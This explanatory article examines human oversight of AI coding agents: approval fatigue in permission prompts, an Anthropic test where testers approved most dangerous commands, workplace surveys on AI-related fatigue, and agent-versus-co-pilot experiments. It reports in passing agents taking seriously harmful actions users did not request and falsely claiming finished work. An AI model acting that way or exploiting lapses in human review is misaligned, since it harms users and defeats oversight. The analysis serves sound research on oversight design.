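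The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate did not change. This decline looks like approval fatigue, but it accounts for only an estimated 36 of the 910 misses. If every tester had refused at the early rate, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, so most testers would have approved the command whenever it appeared.

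The decline also has more than one possible explanation. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic doesn't explain how the experimenters chose when to make the swap. If the timing wasn't random, the people who had already answered 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers, who may have been reading less from the start.

### Fatigue, habit or low expectations

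Anthropic reports how often testers refused dangerous commands but not how often they refused harmless ones. Both figures are needed to separate sensitivity (how well testers distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones) from criterion (how readily they refused any command). Suppose that early in the session testers refused 3% of harmless requests, the rate at which Claude Code users reject permission requests in general. Their sensitivity would then have been about 0.9. If testers later in the session also refused 3%, sensitivity fell to about 0.2, as severe fatigue might cause. If they refused only 0.5%, sensitivity stayed the same and testers were just less willing to refuse commands.

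Even that figure wouldn't show whether testers approve out of habit, because a person who clicks without looking approves both kinds of request. Recording the time spent on each request would help. A tester who approves a long command in half a second has not read it, while one who studies it for 20 seconds and approves it has either misunderstood it or decided it doesn't matter.

The testers may well not have cared about catching mistakes, since the code wasn't theirs and a mistake wouldn't have hurt them. In the formula, the best criterion rises when a catch brings less benefit, just as it does when danger is rarer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that people miss fewer rare targets when they care about the task. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people also detect rare targets better when finding them earns a larger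 reward, though rarity affected them more than reward did. Developers protecting their own projects would therefore probably catch more than 13.6%. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

Their expertise is also uncertain. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, but the caption to its chart calls them developers. This matters because someone who doesn't know what a command does can't recognise it as dangerous, however rested and motivated she is.

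Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the test to justify making the automated check the default. That calls for caution about the comparison, which depends on the choice of dangerous commands. The check missed 11% of the commands in this test, but in Anthropic's earlier evaluation it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions drawn mostly from real sessions. The choice of commands is a weaker explanation for the poor human result, because clearly dangerous commands should have been easier for the testers to catch. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

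Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion, though less directly. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, which would be correct if 97% of requests were acceptable. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they can still object when they think a decision deserves attention.

Many users avoid permission requests altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to approve certain commands in advance, often one broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests. These choices show that these users don't think the requests are worth answering, whether or not they find them tiring.

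Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, but manual approval still did not prevent all serious harm.

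These findings are good evidence that people approve dangerous commands when harmless ones surround them, but weak evidence that fatigue is the main reason. Low expectations and low stakes could explain most of the misses in the 1,053-person test. The drop from 17% to 5% is just as consistent with habit or learning as with fatigue.

### Breaks, planted errors and fewer cases

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities it requires, and they suggest ways to notice when reviewers are becoming less careful. One warning sign is that a reviewer spends less and less time on each decision while her approval rate stays the same. Another is that she takes no longer over complicated actions than over simple ones. Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's output and give the reviewer a break, or move her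 to other work, when she misses them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance.

Planted errors are useful for measuring detection, but it is less clear that they improve it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting extra targets among breast images did not improve detection compared with screening each image twice. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the low-prevalence effect as persisting despite many attempted remedies. Breaks helped Mackworth's observers, but they don't change how likely a request is to be harmless.

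Another approach is to account for a person's fatigue when choosing which cases she sees. Computer scientists use the term *learning to defer* for the general problem of having an AI system decide, case by case, whether to answer by itself or pass the case to a human expert. Most such systems are built on the assumption that the expert is equally accurate all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called FALCON that allows for changes in the expert's accuracy as she tires.

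FALCON counts the cases it has sent to the expert and uses the count to decide whether she or the AI should handle the next one. It learns by trial and error to get as many answers right as possible while keeping the expert's share of the work within set limits. It might give her a hard case while she is fresh but leave an equally hard one to the AI once she is tired.

The expert's fatigue follows a curve that Zhang and colleagues specify in advance. Her accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. In one of their examples, applied to a session of 100 cases, accuracy starts at 90% and peaks after five cases. From then on, her accuracy after *n* cases is

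*0.7 + 0.3 / (1 + e^(0.1 × (n − 37.5)))*

This gives about 85% after 38 cases and 70% by the end.

Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four image collections, with simulated experts whose curves varied randomly within chosen ranges. They averaged accuracy over every possible division of work between the AI and the expert. FALCON scored 74.0 on everyday photographs, against 71.0 for the best rival, and 84.1 against 83.2 on images of colon tissue. With experts who tired quickly, in a pattern it had not specifically trained on, it led 71.7 to 67.5.

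These gains show what a system could achieve if it knew roughly how people tire, not how people actually tire. Zhang and colleagues also tested a fatigue curve based on real mammogram readers, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and FALCON still did better than the alternatives. But they applied that curve to simulated experts judging the colon images, so none of the decisions came from tired people. They acknowledge that fatigue differs between people and that some cases are more tiring than others, though FALCON treats every case as equally tiring. It also assumes people don't recover within a session, although half an hour's rest was enough for Mackworth's observers.

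FALCON's assumption about errors is probably its most serious problem when the task is approving commands. Its simulated experts, when tired, choose any wrong answer with equal probability, but people who have approved hundreds of harmless requests tend to err by approving a dangerous one. A system for them would need to control the share of requests that are dangerous as well as the total number. In the earlier example, if software filtered out enough harmless requests to raise that share from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the developer's best catch rate for the dangerous requests she still saw would rise from 10% to 96%. She would also refuse 62% of the harmless ones, and she would never see any dangerous request that the filter approved.

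## What workers who oversee AI report about fatigue

Anthropic's test of dangerous commands recorded what people approved but not how they felt afterwards. Researchers have mostly studied that by asking workers. In January 2026, researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, and the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 full-time employees of large US companies. The *Harvard Business Review* published their results in March as *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, by Bedard, Kropp and colleagues.

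### "AI brain fry"

Bedard and colleagues define "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools" beyond a person's cognitive capacity. In their survey, 14% of AI users said they had ever experienced it, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*. People described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, slow decisions and headaches.

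A yes to this question is weak evidence about supervision in particular, because it could refer to using AI or overseeing it, and to one bad afternoon or months of strain. Respondents also had to judge for themselves whether AI had tired them. In one example of co-pilot work, a finance director went back and forth with an AI system over ideas and data until the result no longer made sense, and had to leave it until the next day. A senior engineering manager quoted in The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* complained instead of "working harder to manage the tools than to actually solve the problem".

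The rate of AI "brain fry" was highest in marketing (25.9%) and human resources (19.3%), according to UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it’s affecting your business*. Search Engine Journal's *Marketers Report Highest Rates Of AI ‘Brain Fry,’ Report Finds* gives 16% or 17% for operations, software development, finance and IT, and 5% for legal work. Other accounts differ by a point or so, probably because of rounding. If the sample included 100 marketers, the marketing figure would be uncertain by about nine points either way, so the order of the fields at 16% or 17% means little. But if approving agents' commands were the main cause, software developers would probably have reported a higher rate than marketers.

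The survey's other results compare several different pairs of groups, which press accounts sometimes mix up:

| Who is compared | What differed |
|---|---|
| Workers whose AI tools needed a lot of oversight, with those whose tools needed little | Mental effort 14% higher, mental fatigue 12% higher, information overload 19% higher |
| Workers who reported brain fry, with those who did not | Decision fatigue 33% higher, minor errors 11% higher, major errors 39% higher; 34% intended to quit, compared with 25% |
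| Workers who used AI to replace routine tasks, with those who did not | Burnout 15% lower, mental fatigue no lower |
| Workers who felt their employer expected more of them because of AI, with those who did not | Mental fatigue 12% higher |
| Workers who felt their employer valued work-life balance, with those who did not | Mental fatigue 28% lower |

Except for the intention to quit, these are differences in questionnaire scores. On a five-point scale, a 12% higher score could mean 2.8 instead of 2.5. The error figures also come from people's own ratings of how often they made mistakes. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* reports that a third of people with brain fry had decision fatigue, which is probably a misreading of the 33% higher score.

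The first row matters most for supervision. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), a technology commentator, describes high oversight as using tools that need continuous monitoring. Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*, gives reading and interpreting text from a language model as an example of high oversight, and having an agent complete administrative tasks as an example of low oversight. In that example, the high-oversight worker is close to using a co-pilot, and the low-oversight worker has a co-worker that she mostly leaves alone. ITPro and The Decoder, however, associate high oversight with directly overseeing agents. Under either description, people who watched their AI tools less were less tired, as one would expect if supervising each step is more tiring than reviewing plans or results. But the comparison doesn't show which of these kinds of supervision the low-oversight workers were doing.

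Bedard and colleagues also asked how many AI tools people used. Self-rated productivity was higher with two tools than with one, slightly higher still with three, and lower with four or more. This doesn't show that a fourth tool makes someone less productive, because people with four tools may have more fragmented jobs and self-ratings can be wrong. Experienced developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speed.

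### Less burnout but no less fatigue

People who used AI to replace routine or repetitive tasks had 15% lower burnout scores, but their mental fatigue was no lower. Bedard and colleagues say the results differ because burnout questionnaires mostly measure physical and emotional distress, while acute mental fatigue comes from pushing attention, working memory and self-control past their limits.

Suppose an accounts clerk spends half her day copying figures from invoices and half deciding which disputed bills to pay. An AI system takes over the copying, and she spends the freed hours deciding more disputes and checking the AI's figures. She dreads her job less than before, so her burnout score falls. But she now makes decisions all day, and by four o'clock she has trouble following an argument.

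The survey makes her case plausible but doesn't show how common it is. People who handed over routine tasks had lower burnout scores, while people with a lot of oversight had higher fatigue scores, and some workers are presumably in both groups. Gabriella Kellerman, one of the survey's authors, told UNLEASH that employers who look only for burnout won't notice brain fry. UNLEASH also reports that people with brain fry did not have burnout, but a single survey can't rule out that months of brain fry could lead to burnout later.

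Fatigue didn't fall at all when AI took over part of the work, possibly because the easy tasks had been giving people a rest. *AI promises to free workers from grunt work* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports this argument from the psychotherapist Amy Morin. People have limited attention, and sorting an inbox uses little of it while still feeling productive. If AI takes the easy tasks and harder ones fill the time, people run out of energy sooner and lose the chance to come back to a difficult problem with a fresh view.

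There is little evidence that dull tasks such as data entry are restful. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites research from the University of Texas at Austin in which every five minutes of low-effort, low-distraction pauses raised productivity by 7.12%. Lunch breaks lowered productivity afterward, apparently because people had stopped thinking about the work and had to get back into it. But the study examined pauses rather than tasks like data entry, and it measured productivity rather than tiredness. Research on vigilance also gives reason for doubt, since watching for rare signals is monotonous but still hard work. A dull task is probably restful only if it needs little attention.

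BCG's result doesn't settle the matter either, because fatigue would stay the same if the lost rest cancelled out the saved effort or if the routine tasks had never tired anyone. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving two groups the same amount of demanding work and mixing easy tasks into only one group's day.

### Prompts during lunch

AI can also take away real breaks. In *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, Ranganathan and Ye (2026) studied a US technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They observed the office two days a week, followed internal communication channels and held more than 40 in-depth interviews. The company paid for AI subscriptions but didn't require anyone to use them.

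Employees worked faster, took on more kinds of task and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. Product managers and designers started writing code. Engineers then had to review it, coach their colleagues and finish their incomplete changes. Much of this extra work happened in chat threads and quick conversations at someone's desk, where a manager would hardly notice it.

People also sent prompts during lunch, in meetings and while waiting for files to load. Some sent a "quick last prompt" before leaving their desks so the AI could work while they were away. Each prompt felt trivial, but some workers realised later that their breaks no longer refreshed them as much. Many kept several tasks going at once, such as writing code by hand while an AI produced another version. They felt more pressure than before they used AI.

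This suggests that delegating whole tasks may not be restful. While an AI co-worker runs for twenty minutes, its user has no decisions to make about that task. She could rest, but people at this company tended to start something else. Fewer checks per task won't make anyone less tired if the number of tasks grows to match.

Ranganathan and Ye recommend holding non-urgent updates until a natural break in the work, which fits Bailey and Konstan's finding that interruptions between tasks do less damage than interruptions in the middle of one. Ranganathan and Ye's evidence on fatigue is limited. They studied one company, without comparing it to a similar company that didn't use AI, and they describe the research as still in progress. They base their warnings of burnout and poorer decisions on observation and interviews, and did not measure either.

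### Six hours of "botsitting"

For *The Work AI Index 2026*, Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. They use *botsitting* to mean the mostly unnoticed work of getting something usable out of AI, such as explaining the background to a task, checking the answers and fixing what went wrong. Workers said they spent an average of 6.4 hours a week on botsitting, or 37% of their time with AI. They spent 36% producing work with AI and 27% learning the tools and building agents.

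Only about a third of the 6.4 hours is supervision in the sense of checking what the AI has produced. The other activities differ in how tiring they seem to be:

| Activity | Hours per week | Increase in the odds of feeling worn out by AI, for each additional 10% of AI time |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the AI context | 2.3 | 25% |
| Supervising its output | 2.2 | About 10% |
| Debugging its mistakes | 1.7 | 40% |
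| Cleaning up and switching tools | 0.2 | About 10% |

Odds make the differences look somewhat larger than they are. If 35% of workers felt worn out initially, a 40% increase in the odds would raise the share to 43%. Repairing output was the most tiring part of the work, while checking it was among the least tiring. If this pattern reflects cause and effect, a co-worker should be less tiring than a co-pilot only when its work rarely needs repair. Handing over a whole task may also require more explanation at the start, and giving context came second in the table.

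The total of 6.4 hours isn't a measure of wasted time. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* compares it with the 11 hours a week that workers say AI automation saves them, and concludes that other work offsets more than half of the saving. That holds only if workers reported the 11 hours without first subtracting the time they spend checking, and many may have subtracted it. People also have to gather information and correct mistakes when they work without AI. Workers who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40% of their AI time botsitting, compared with 33% for those who got the least from it.

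Fatigue and careless checking went together. Workers who felt worn out by AI spent 43% of their AI time botsitting, compared with 34% for the others. Of those who felt worn out, 95% admitted to what Hinds and colleagues call "botshitting", compared with 55% of the rest. Hinds and colleagues see a cycle in which checking tires people, tired people let bad work through, and the bad work needs more checking. That may be right, but "botshitting" also covers behavior that has little to do with tiredness, such as using AI tools an employer hasn't approved. The share of workers who sometimes deliver AI-generated work they couldn't explain, 41%, is more relevant. Tight deadlines could also cause both the tiredness and the carelessness.

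*Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) comes from the Work AI Institute of Glean, which has a direct interest in these results because it sells software for connecting AI to a business's internal information. The report emphasises that 50% of workers whose AI lacked such context felt worn out by it, compared with 18% of other workers. Several university researchers co-wrote the report, which gives it some credibility, but one of them is Ranganathan, so it isn't an entirely independent confirmation of the field study.

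### Separating oversight from overwork

People in both surveys answered only once, and those who oversee a lot of AI differ from other workers in many ways. According to Search Engine Journal, Bedard and colleagues describe many of the heaviest users as their companies' "superstars". These people may take on too much with or without AI.

Oversight also tends to come with a larger workload. Bedard and colleagues found that added workload was the second main predictor of strain, and they argue that oversight and added workload together give a worker more outcomes to watch in the same time. An invented example shows that workload alone could produce the 12% difference in fatigue found in BCG's survey. Suppose oversight has no effect on fatigue, but a heavier workload raises the average fatigue score from 2.5 to 3.3. If AI has increased the workload of 60% of the high-oversight workers and 20%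 of the others, the two groups will average 2.98 and 2.66, a difference of 12%. Comparing people with similar workloads would help, but workload is hard to measure well by asking people who are already tired.

The causation could also be reversed, because tired people may find the same tool more demanding to watch. And because workers rated both their working conditions and their fatigue, those who are unhappy at work may give poor ratings to everything. BCG's largest difference in mental fatigue, 28%, was between workers who felt their employer valued work-life balance and those who did not, more than twice the difference between high and low oversight. A considerate employer may protect people from fatigue, but part of the difference may reflect general job satisfaction.

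The Decoder points out that BCG has its own interest here because it advises companies on introducing AI. The Decoder also says brain fry may be a passing effect of learning new tools. The results conflict with Wu and colleagues' survey, in which most developers said agents reduced their mental effort, and with Microsoft's small office experiment.

### Surveys that follow the same people

Apparently nobody has repeated the BCG survey. Warsaw Business Journal's *AI creating cognitive overload as workload increases* (2026), published on 1 December, still relied on its sample of 1,488 workers. Some of the supporting literature is less independent than it looks. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026), a paper on software engineering, cites a commentator named Khare on "AI fatigue" alongside the *Harvard Business Review*, but its quotations from Khare closely match passages in Ranganathan and Ye's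 article.

New evidence from software workers is preliminary. In *Technostress in the Age of AI*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) analysed written answers from 121 software professionals in 26 countries, collected up to the beginning of August. They conclude that AI-related stress comes partly from learning new tools and partly from managing the work and technical responsibilities that AI brings. But they asked for experiences in which AI made work harder or more stressful, so the answers can't show how common these are. A larger analysis, which will include emotional exhaustion, is still to come.

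The best long-term data come from Finland, where Savolainen, Osma and colleagues (2026), in *Social comparison contributes to work exhaustion*, surveyed 2,109 workers in autumn 2024 and followed up twice over the next year. The last round had 1,479 participants. They measured exhaustion with questions from the Maslach Burnout Inventory. Daily AI users were no more exhausted than other workers, and people who started using AI daily did not become detectably more exhausted. Workers who often compared themselves with others were more exhausted, whether or not they used AI much.

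This is evidence against the idea that using AI is exhausting in itself, but it is little evidence about supervision, because Savolainen and colleagues asked how often people used AI, not how closely they had to watch it. Fewer than 300 people in each round reported daily use, so the study could have missed a small effect. A second analysis counted the kinds of AI tools people used. Exhaustion was very slightly higher when people used more kinds than usual, but the result fell just short of statistical significance. The last round was in autumn 2025, before much of the recent growth in the use of agents.

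A shorter study suggests that AI use and burnout may each increase the other. Wang and Li (2026), in *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout*, surveyed 313 employees in China twice, one month apart. Those who used AI more at first had slightly higher burnout a month later, after accounting for their earlier burnout. AI use explained only about 1% of the variation. Most of the effect was on how competent people felt at their jobs, and the effect on emotional exhaustion was not statistically significant. People with more burnout at first also used AI more a month later, although this result weakened when Wang and Li analysed the data another way. If exhausted people turn to AI for relief, one-off surveys will overstate how tiring AI is.

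Randomised trials avoid this problem, and the few that exist mostly come from healthcare. *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout* (Fang, Han and Ma, 2026) reviewed 43 studies, three of them randomised. In one trial, 66 healthcare practitioners were given an AI scribe at staggered dates. The software listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The practitioners' combined score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points (uncertainty range 0.25 to 0.62). By contrast, in a survey of 6,726 Chinese radiologists, those who used AI had about 20% higher odds of burnout. The survey was taken only once, so the difference may exist because burnt-out or overloaded radiologists used AI more.

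A scribe typically gives the doctor one draft to check after each visit, which is closer to reviewing results than to approving steps. The trial suggests that people can supervise an AI system this way and be less exhausted than they were without it. It didn't test a scribe that asked for approval of every sentence, so it doesn't show whether that would have been worse.

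## An experiment comparing a co-pilot with an agent

The scribe trial compared working with AI to working without it, so it could not show whether a co-worker is easier on people than a co-pilot. Testing that requires giving the same people both. Chen and colleagues did this in April and May 2025, in what they describe as the first controlled study of how developers work with coding agents.

### Forty minutes with each tool

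All 20 students used GitHub Copilot at least once a week, and none had used a coding agent. Most had at least three years of professional programming experience. Each spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 with OpenHands, in random order, on similar tasks. Some students fixed bugs in large existing programs, some added features to a large existing program, and some collected data from the web and analysed it. Chen and colleagues chose bugs and data problems that OpenHands had failed to solve alone, so that the user would have something to contribute.

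The dark-mode example comes from one of the feature tasks. Participants had to give matplotlib, a charting library, a function that turns any chart dark. The function had to change the background, lighten the text, keep the grid lines visible and preserve the colours of the data. Calling it a second time had to restore the original chart.

As in that example, Copilot users did the setup and testing themselves, while OpenHands did most of that work for its users. To write the code, Copilot users usually asked the chat panel instead of relying on autocomplete. One participant had no idea how matplotlib's code was organised but said the agent made it possible to understand the task while doing it.

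### More correct solutions in about the same time

| | Copilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved correctly | 25% | 60% |
| User's own time per correct solution | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Total time per correct solution, including the agent's running time | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

The difference in correct solutions is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). It was largest on the two data problems, which nobody solved with Copilot. One of these required assembling and analysing a dataset of at least 50 home sales in Pearl City, Hawaii, which was hard to do in 40 minutes.

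Participants also compared the tools on five-point scales, with 3 as neutral. On average, they agreed that the agent involved less cognitive load (3.95, p = 0.0006) and let them accomplish new tasks (4.25). They had no clear preference on speed, satisfaction or staying in the flow of work. Fifty-five percent found Copilot's output easier to understand, though that result could be chance (p = 0.07).

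According to RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?*, 60% of participants would still choose Copilot over the agent for everyday work. They were used to Copilot, and several complained that the agent was slow or did too much. One participant hadn't expected ten files of more than 1,000 lines each, and asked the agent whether the code could have been simpler.

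### Where the effort went

The agent saved its users much of the work of setup and debugging. For the participant who needed about eight minutes to set up Python for Copilot, that time was equal to nearly two-thirds of the average 12.6-minute difference. Setup is tedious, but it either works or fails visibly, so the agent's user hardly has to check it. Some of the reduction in load therefore probably came from not having to do setup, which is little evidence of how tiring it is to supervise an AI.

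When debugging, users mostly questioned the agent instead of running the code themselves. One user asked whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. Chen and colleagues suspect that checking an agent's work takes more effort than verifying code completions, since users still spent more than 12 minutes per solution while writing very little. The agent saved the least time on bug fixes.

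Asking the agent about its own work is quick, but the answers can be wrong. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

The experiment also can't show how much of the relief came from OpenHands doing more of the work than Copilot and how much came from users supervising that work less closely. Chen and colleagues didn't test an agent that stopped for approval before every command. Such an agent would have done just as much of the work, but its users might have found it far more demanding.

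### Problems with the time figures

Chen and colleagues measured user time differently for the two tools. They counted all the time from start to finish with Copilot, but with OpenHands they counted only the time between the agent's last action before a message and its first action after it. They therefore left out any time participants spent watching the agent work. The agent ran for 15.4 minutes on average, so if participants watched for half of that, they spent about 20 minutes attending to the task, and OpenHands saved them about 5 minutes rather than 12.6.

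The averages also include very few people, because they leave out incomplete and incorrect solutions. With 20 participants, 25% and 60% are 5 and 12 solutions. The difference between the averages is less than twice its standard error, so it would not be statistically significant by itself. Chen and colleagues report p = 0.01, presumably after adjusting for the task. The averages also cover different tasks, since only agent users solved the data problems. However, leaving out the failures may well favour Copilot if many of the people who failed with it used their full 40 minutes.

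The size of the saving depended on which tool people used first. Chen and colleagues think that participants may have learned how to approach the next task even from an unsuccessful agent. Copilot's chat panel had an agent mode at the time. If some participants used it, the experiment understates the difference between a co-pilot and an agent.

Three of the four researchers were affiliated with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. They published results unflattering to their product, including the preference for Copilot. But they also chose the tasks and how to count user time, and both choices affect the main result.

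### Problems with the load rating

The evidence on cognitive load is a single rating from each participant, given after both sessions. Participants could do the sessions on separate occasions, so some may have been comparing a recent session with an earlier one they had to remember. The wording may also have affected the ratings, because the survey asked whether people agreed that they had *less* cognitive load with OpenHands, and people tend to agree with statements put to them. Participants also leaned towards agreeing with the statements about understanding and future use, which favoured Copilot. A tendency to agree probably doesn't explain the whole result, because participants did not clearly agree that the agent was faster or kept them in the flow.

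Overall impressions can also differ from ratings of individual tasks. In *Beyond Productivity*, Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues (2026) followed 21 developers at the software company SAP for four days in the same spring. The developers tended to agree that working with AI took less mental effort. But when they rated each task, they rated the load about one point higher on a seven-point scale for tasks done with AI, after adjustment for the broad type of task and its length. They may have used AI for their hardest tasks, which would make it look more demanding than it is. But their general impression could also be too favourable, and so could Chen and colleagues' rating, which is closer to a general impression.

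White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, tested whether people notice the effort of working with AI. Twenty students read short Java programs, some with an AI chat assistant and some without. Every few seconds a small motor on the arm or shoulder vibrated, and the student had to press a button. People respond more slowly when a task takes more of their attention. Reaction times were 11.2% longer with AI, but the students' ratings on NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire, did not change. Reactions were still about 7% slower during a quiz afterwards, when the AI was no longer available. The experiment shows that a questionnaire can miss a moderate difference in load. It doesn't show that agents are harder work than co-pilots, because White and colleagues tested neither.

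People may also report less load because they trust the tool. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals analysed data with an agent. Those who trusted it more reported lower load, but their work was no better.

### Comparisons with later tools

OpenHands ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the experiment, and agents have improved much since. An agent now could probably easily fix the bugs that OpenHands could not fix alone in spring 2025. Current users may have less to correct, and they have had more practice with agents.

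The closest later comparison also found lower workload with the agent. Appelt and Glauben (2026), in *From Assistants to Agents*, gave 24 developers tasks in an existing codebase, using either Copilot's Ask mode, which answers questions, or its Agent mode. Agent mode cut the average NASA-TLX workload score by 57.4% and task completion time by 61.7%, whereas OpenHands had saved no time overall. Both modes belong to the same product, so interface differences are less likely to explain the results than in the earlier study. However, correctness did not significantly improve, and users shifted from active collaboration to passive supervision.

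This shift may mean that agents feel easy because people check less. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a web game based on tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their code, and half used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines. The agent users did better on the game but much worse on questions about their own code. When everyone had to extend the game with only the chatbot, the agent users did little better than the others, despite starting from better code. They still preferred the agent, and one said, "I didn't have to think at all."

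Few of the agent users examined each change. Seven of them accepted edits file by file at some point, and they averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who let edits through automatically. The careful reviewers also had somewhat stronger backgrounds, so reviewing doesn't explain the whole difference. The chatbot was more limited than a normal co-pilot because it couldn't see the students' code, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much understanding people lose by switching to an agent. Still, agent users would save less effort if an employer required them to understand what they submit.

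In everyday use, leaving more to the agent doesn't always save time. *SWE-chat* (2026) analysed real sessions with coding agents from January to September 2026. "Vibe coding" sessions, in which people left the coding to the agent, took longer per 100 lines of finished code than sessions in which they worked with it more closely. People chose how to work, so the two kinds of session may have involved different tasks.

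### From one task to a working day

Even if an agent halves the effort of a task, its user may not be less tired by evening. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers as they adopted successive kinds of AI tools. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone brought the total increase to 180%, doubling the number of commits made with autocomplete alone. If each commit takes half the effort but the developer handles twice as many, her total effort doesn't fall. This is only a rough comparison, because commits aren't whole tasks and the study didn't measure effort.

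People could rest during the 15 minutes in which the agent works alone, but employees in Ranganathan and Ye's field study tended to fill such gaps with other work. Doing so may make the collaboration less pleasant. For *KOLAB*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) recorded 50 professionals from 40 occupations as they used Claude for their own work. Those whose activity overlapped more with the agent's rated the collaboration lower, though the relationship was weak.

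### Outside programming

Using a finished AI analysis can take more mental effort than building one with the AI. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) gave 800 people 15 minutes and 15 documents to prepare for a negotiation with a militia member who controlled access to a refugee camp. One group received a complete AI analysis of both sides' positions. Another group started with an empty version of the same framework and filled it in by talking to the AI. Those who received the finished analysis reported more mental effort (6.55 compared with 6.17 on a seven-point scale), and their preparation was not detectably better.

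The tasks required different things of people, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the programming experiments. A student could submit working code without understanding it, whereas a negotiator has to absorb an analysis before she can use it. Delegation may therefore save more effort when the user can judge the result by testing it than when she has to know its contents. The evidence for this is limited, because neither AI system was an agent that carried out a task on its own, and fewer than half of the people assigned to each of these two groups completed the study.

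Direct comparisons of assistants with agents in office work have mostly focused on output. Perplexity, an AI search company, compared its own assistant and agent, and the agent did better. Three of the four authors worked for the company (PPC Land, *perplexity co authored the study that praises its own ai agents*). A Harvard trial registered for February 2026, *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, was designed to compare workplace agents with Microsoft's standard Copilot on quality and productivity.

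A test of fatigue would have to run for days. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment of a suitable size, with 647 customer service workers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. For 17 days in August 2024, some of them supervised an agent on the chats it could handle and answered the rest themselves, while the others answered every chat. A similar experiment could compare a co-pilot with a co-worker over whole working days if researchers added a third group whose AI only drafted replies, and asked all the workers how tired they were at the start and end of each shift.

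## Approving plans and stepping in when needed

The experiments on co-pilots and agents mostly let participants decide how closely to supervise. Someone who already works with an agent has a narrower choice between approving each action and approving a plan, then stepping in only when needed.

### From request to finished change

In a plan review, the agent studies the task without changing anything and proposes the stages of the work. The person corrects the goals and constraints, and then the agent starts. The person returns at agreed points or when the agent asks.

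Suppose the developer hands over the dark-mode bug this way. The agent reads the files and proposes to find where the program sets label colours, add a light colour for dark mode, make the labels change when a user switches modes, and run the tests. She notices that the plan would change a colour file that another program also uses, and that it doesn't include a check of light mode. She tells the agent not to change the shared file, adds a light-mode test to the plan, and asks the agent to stop before running the tests so she can look at a chart. While working, the agent finds two possible places for the new colour and asks which she prefers. She answers, looks at the chart when the agent stops, and later reads the finished change.

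Approving each step would involve many more decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the user sent about four messages and each set off about ten actions, for a total of roughly 40. Not all of them need approval. According to AI Agent Index's *Claude Code*, the agent asks before it runs commands, edits files or reads files outside the folder where it started. If half of the 40 actions only read files inside that folder, the developer would face 20 requests.

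| | Approving each step | Approving the plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Decisions** | About 20 requests | One plan, one question, one look at the chart, one final check |
| **A typical decision** | May the agent run this command? | May the agent change a file that another program uses? |
| **What she needs to know** | What the command does | What she wants and how people use the program |
| **What she can easily miss** | That the whole approach is wrong | That the agent did something outside the plan |

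If the four decisions on the right took 2, 1, 2 and 10 minutes, and she needed half a minute after each to get back to her own work, they would take 17 minutes in total. Step approval would be quicker only if she spent less than about 50 seconds on each request, including the time to resume. People who click through routine commands easily spend less than that, so plan review saves time only compared with careful step approval.

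Claude Code users already make most of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, and leave most execution decisions, such as which files to change, to Claude. An AI model that sorted the decisions in Anthropic's sessions attributed about 70% of planning decisions and about 20% of execution decisions to people. Claude took about eight actions per message when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

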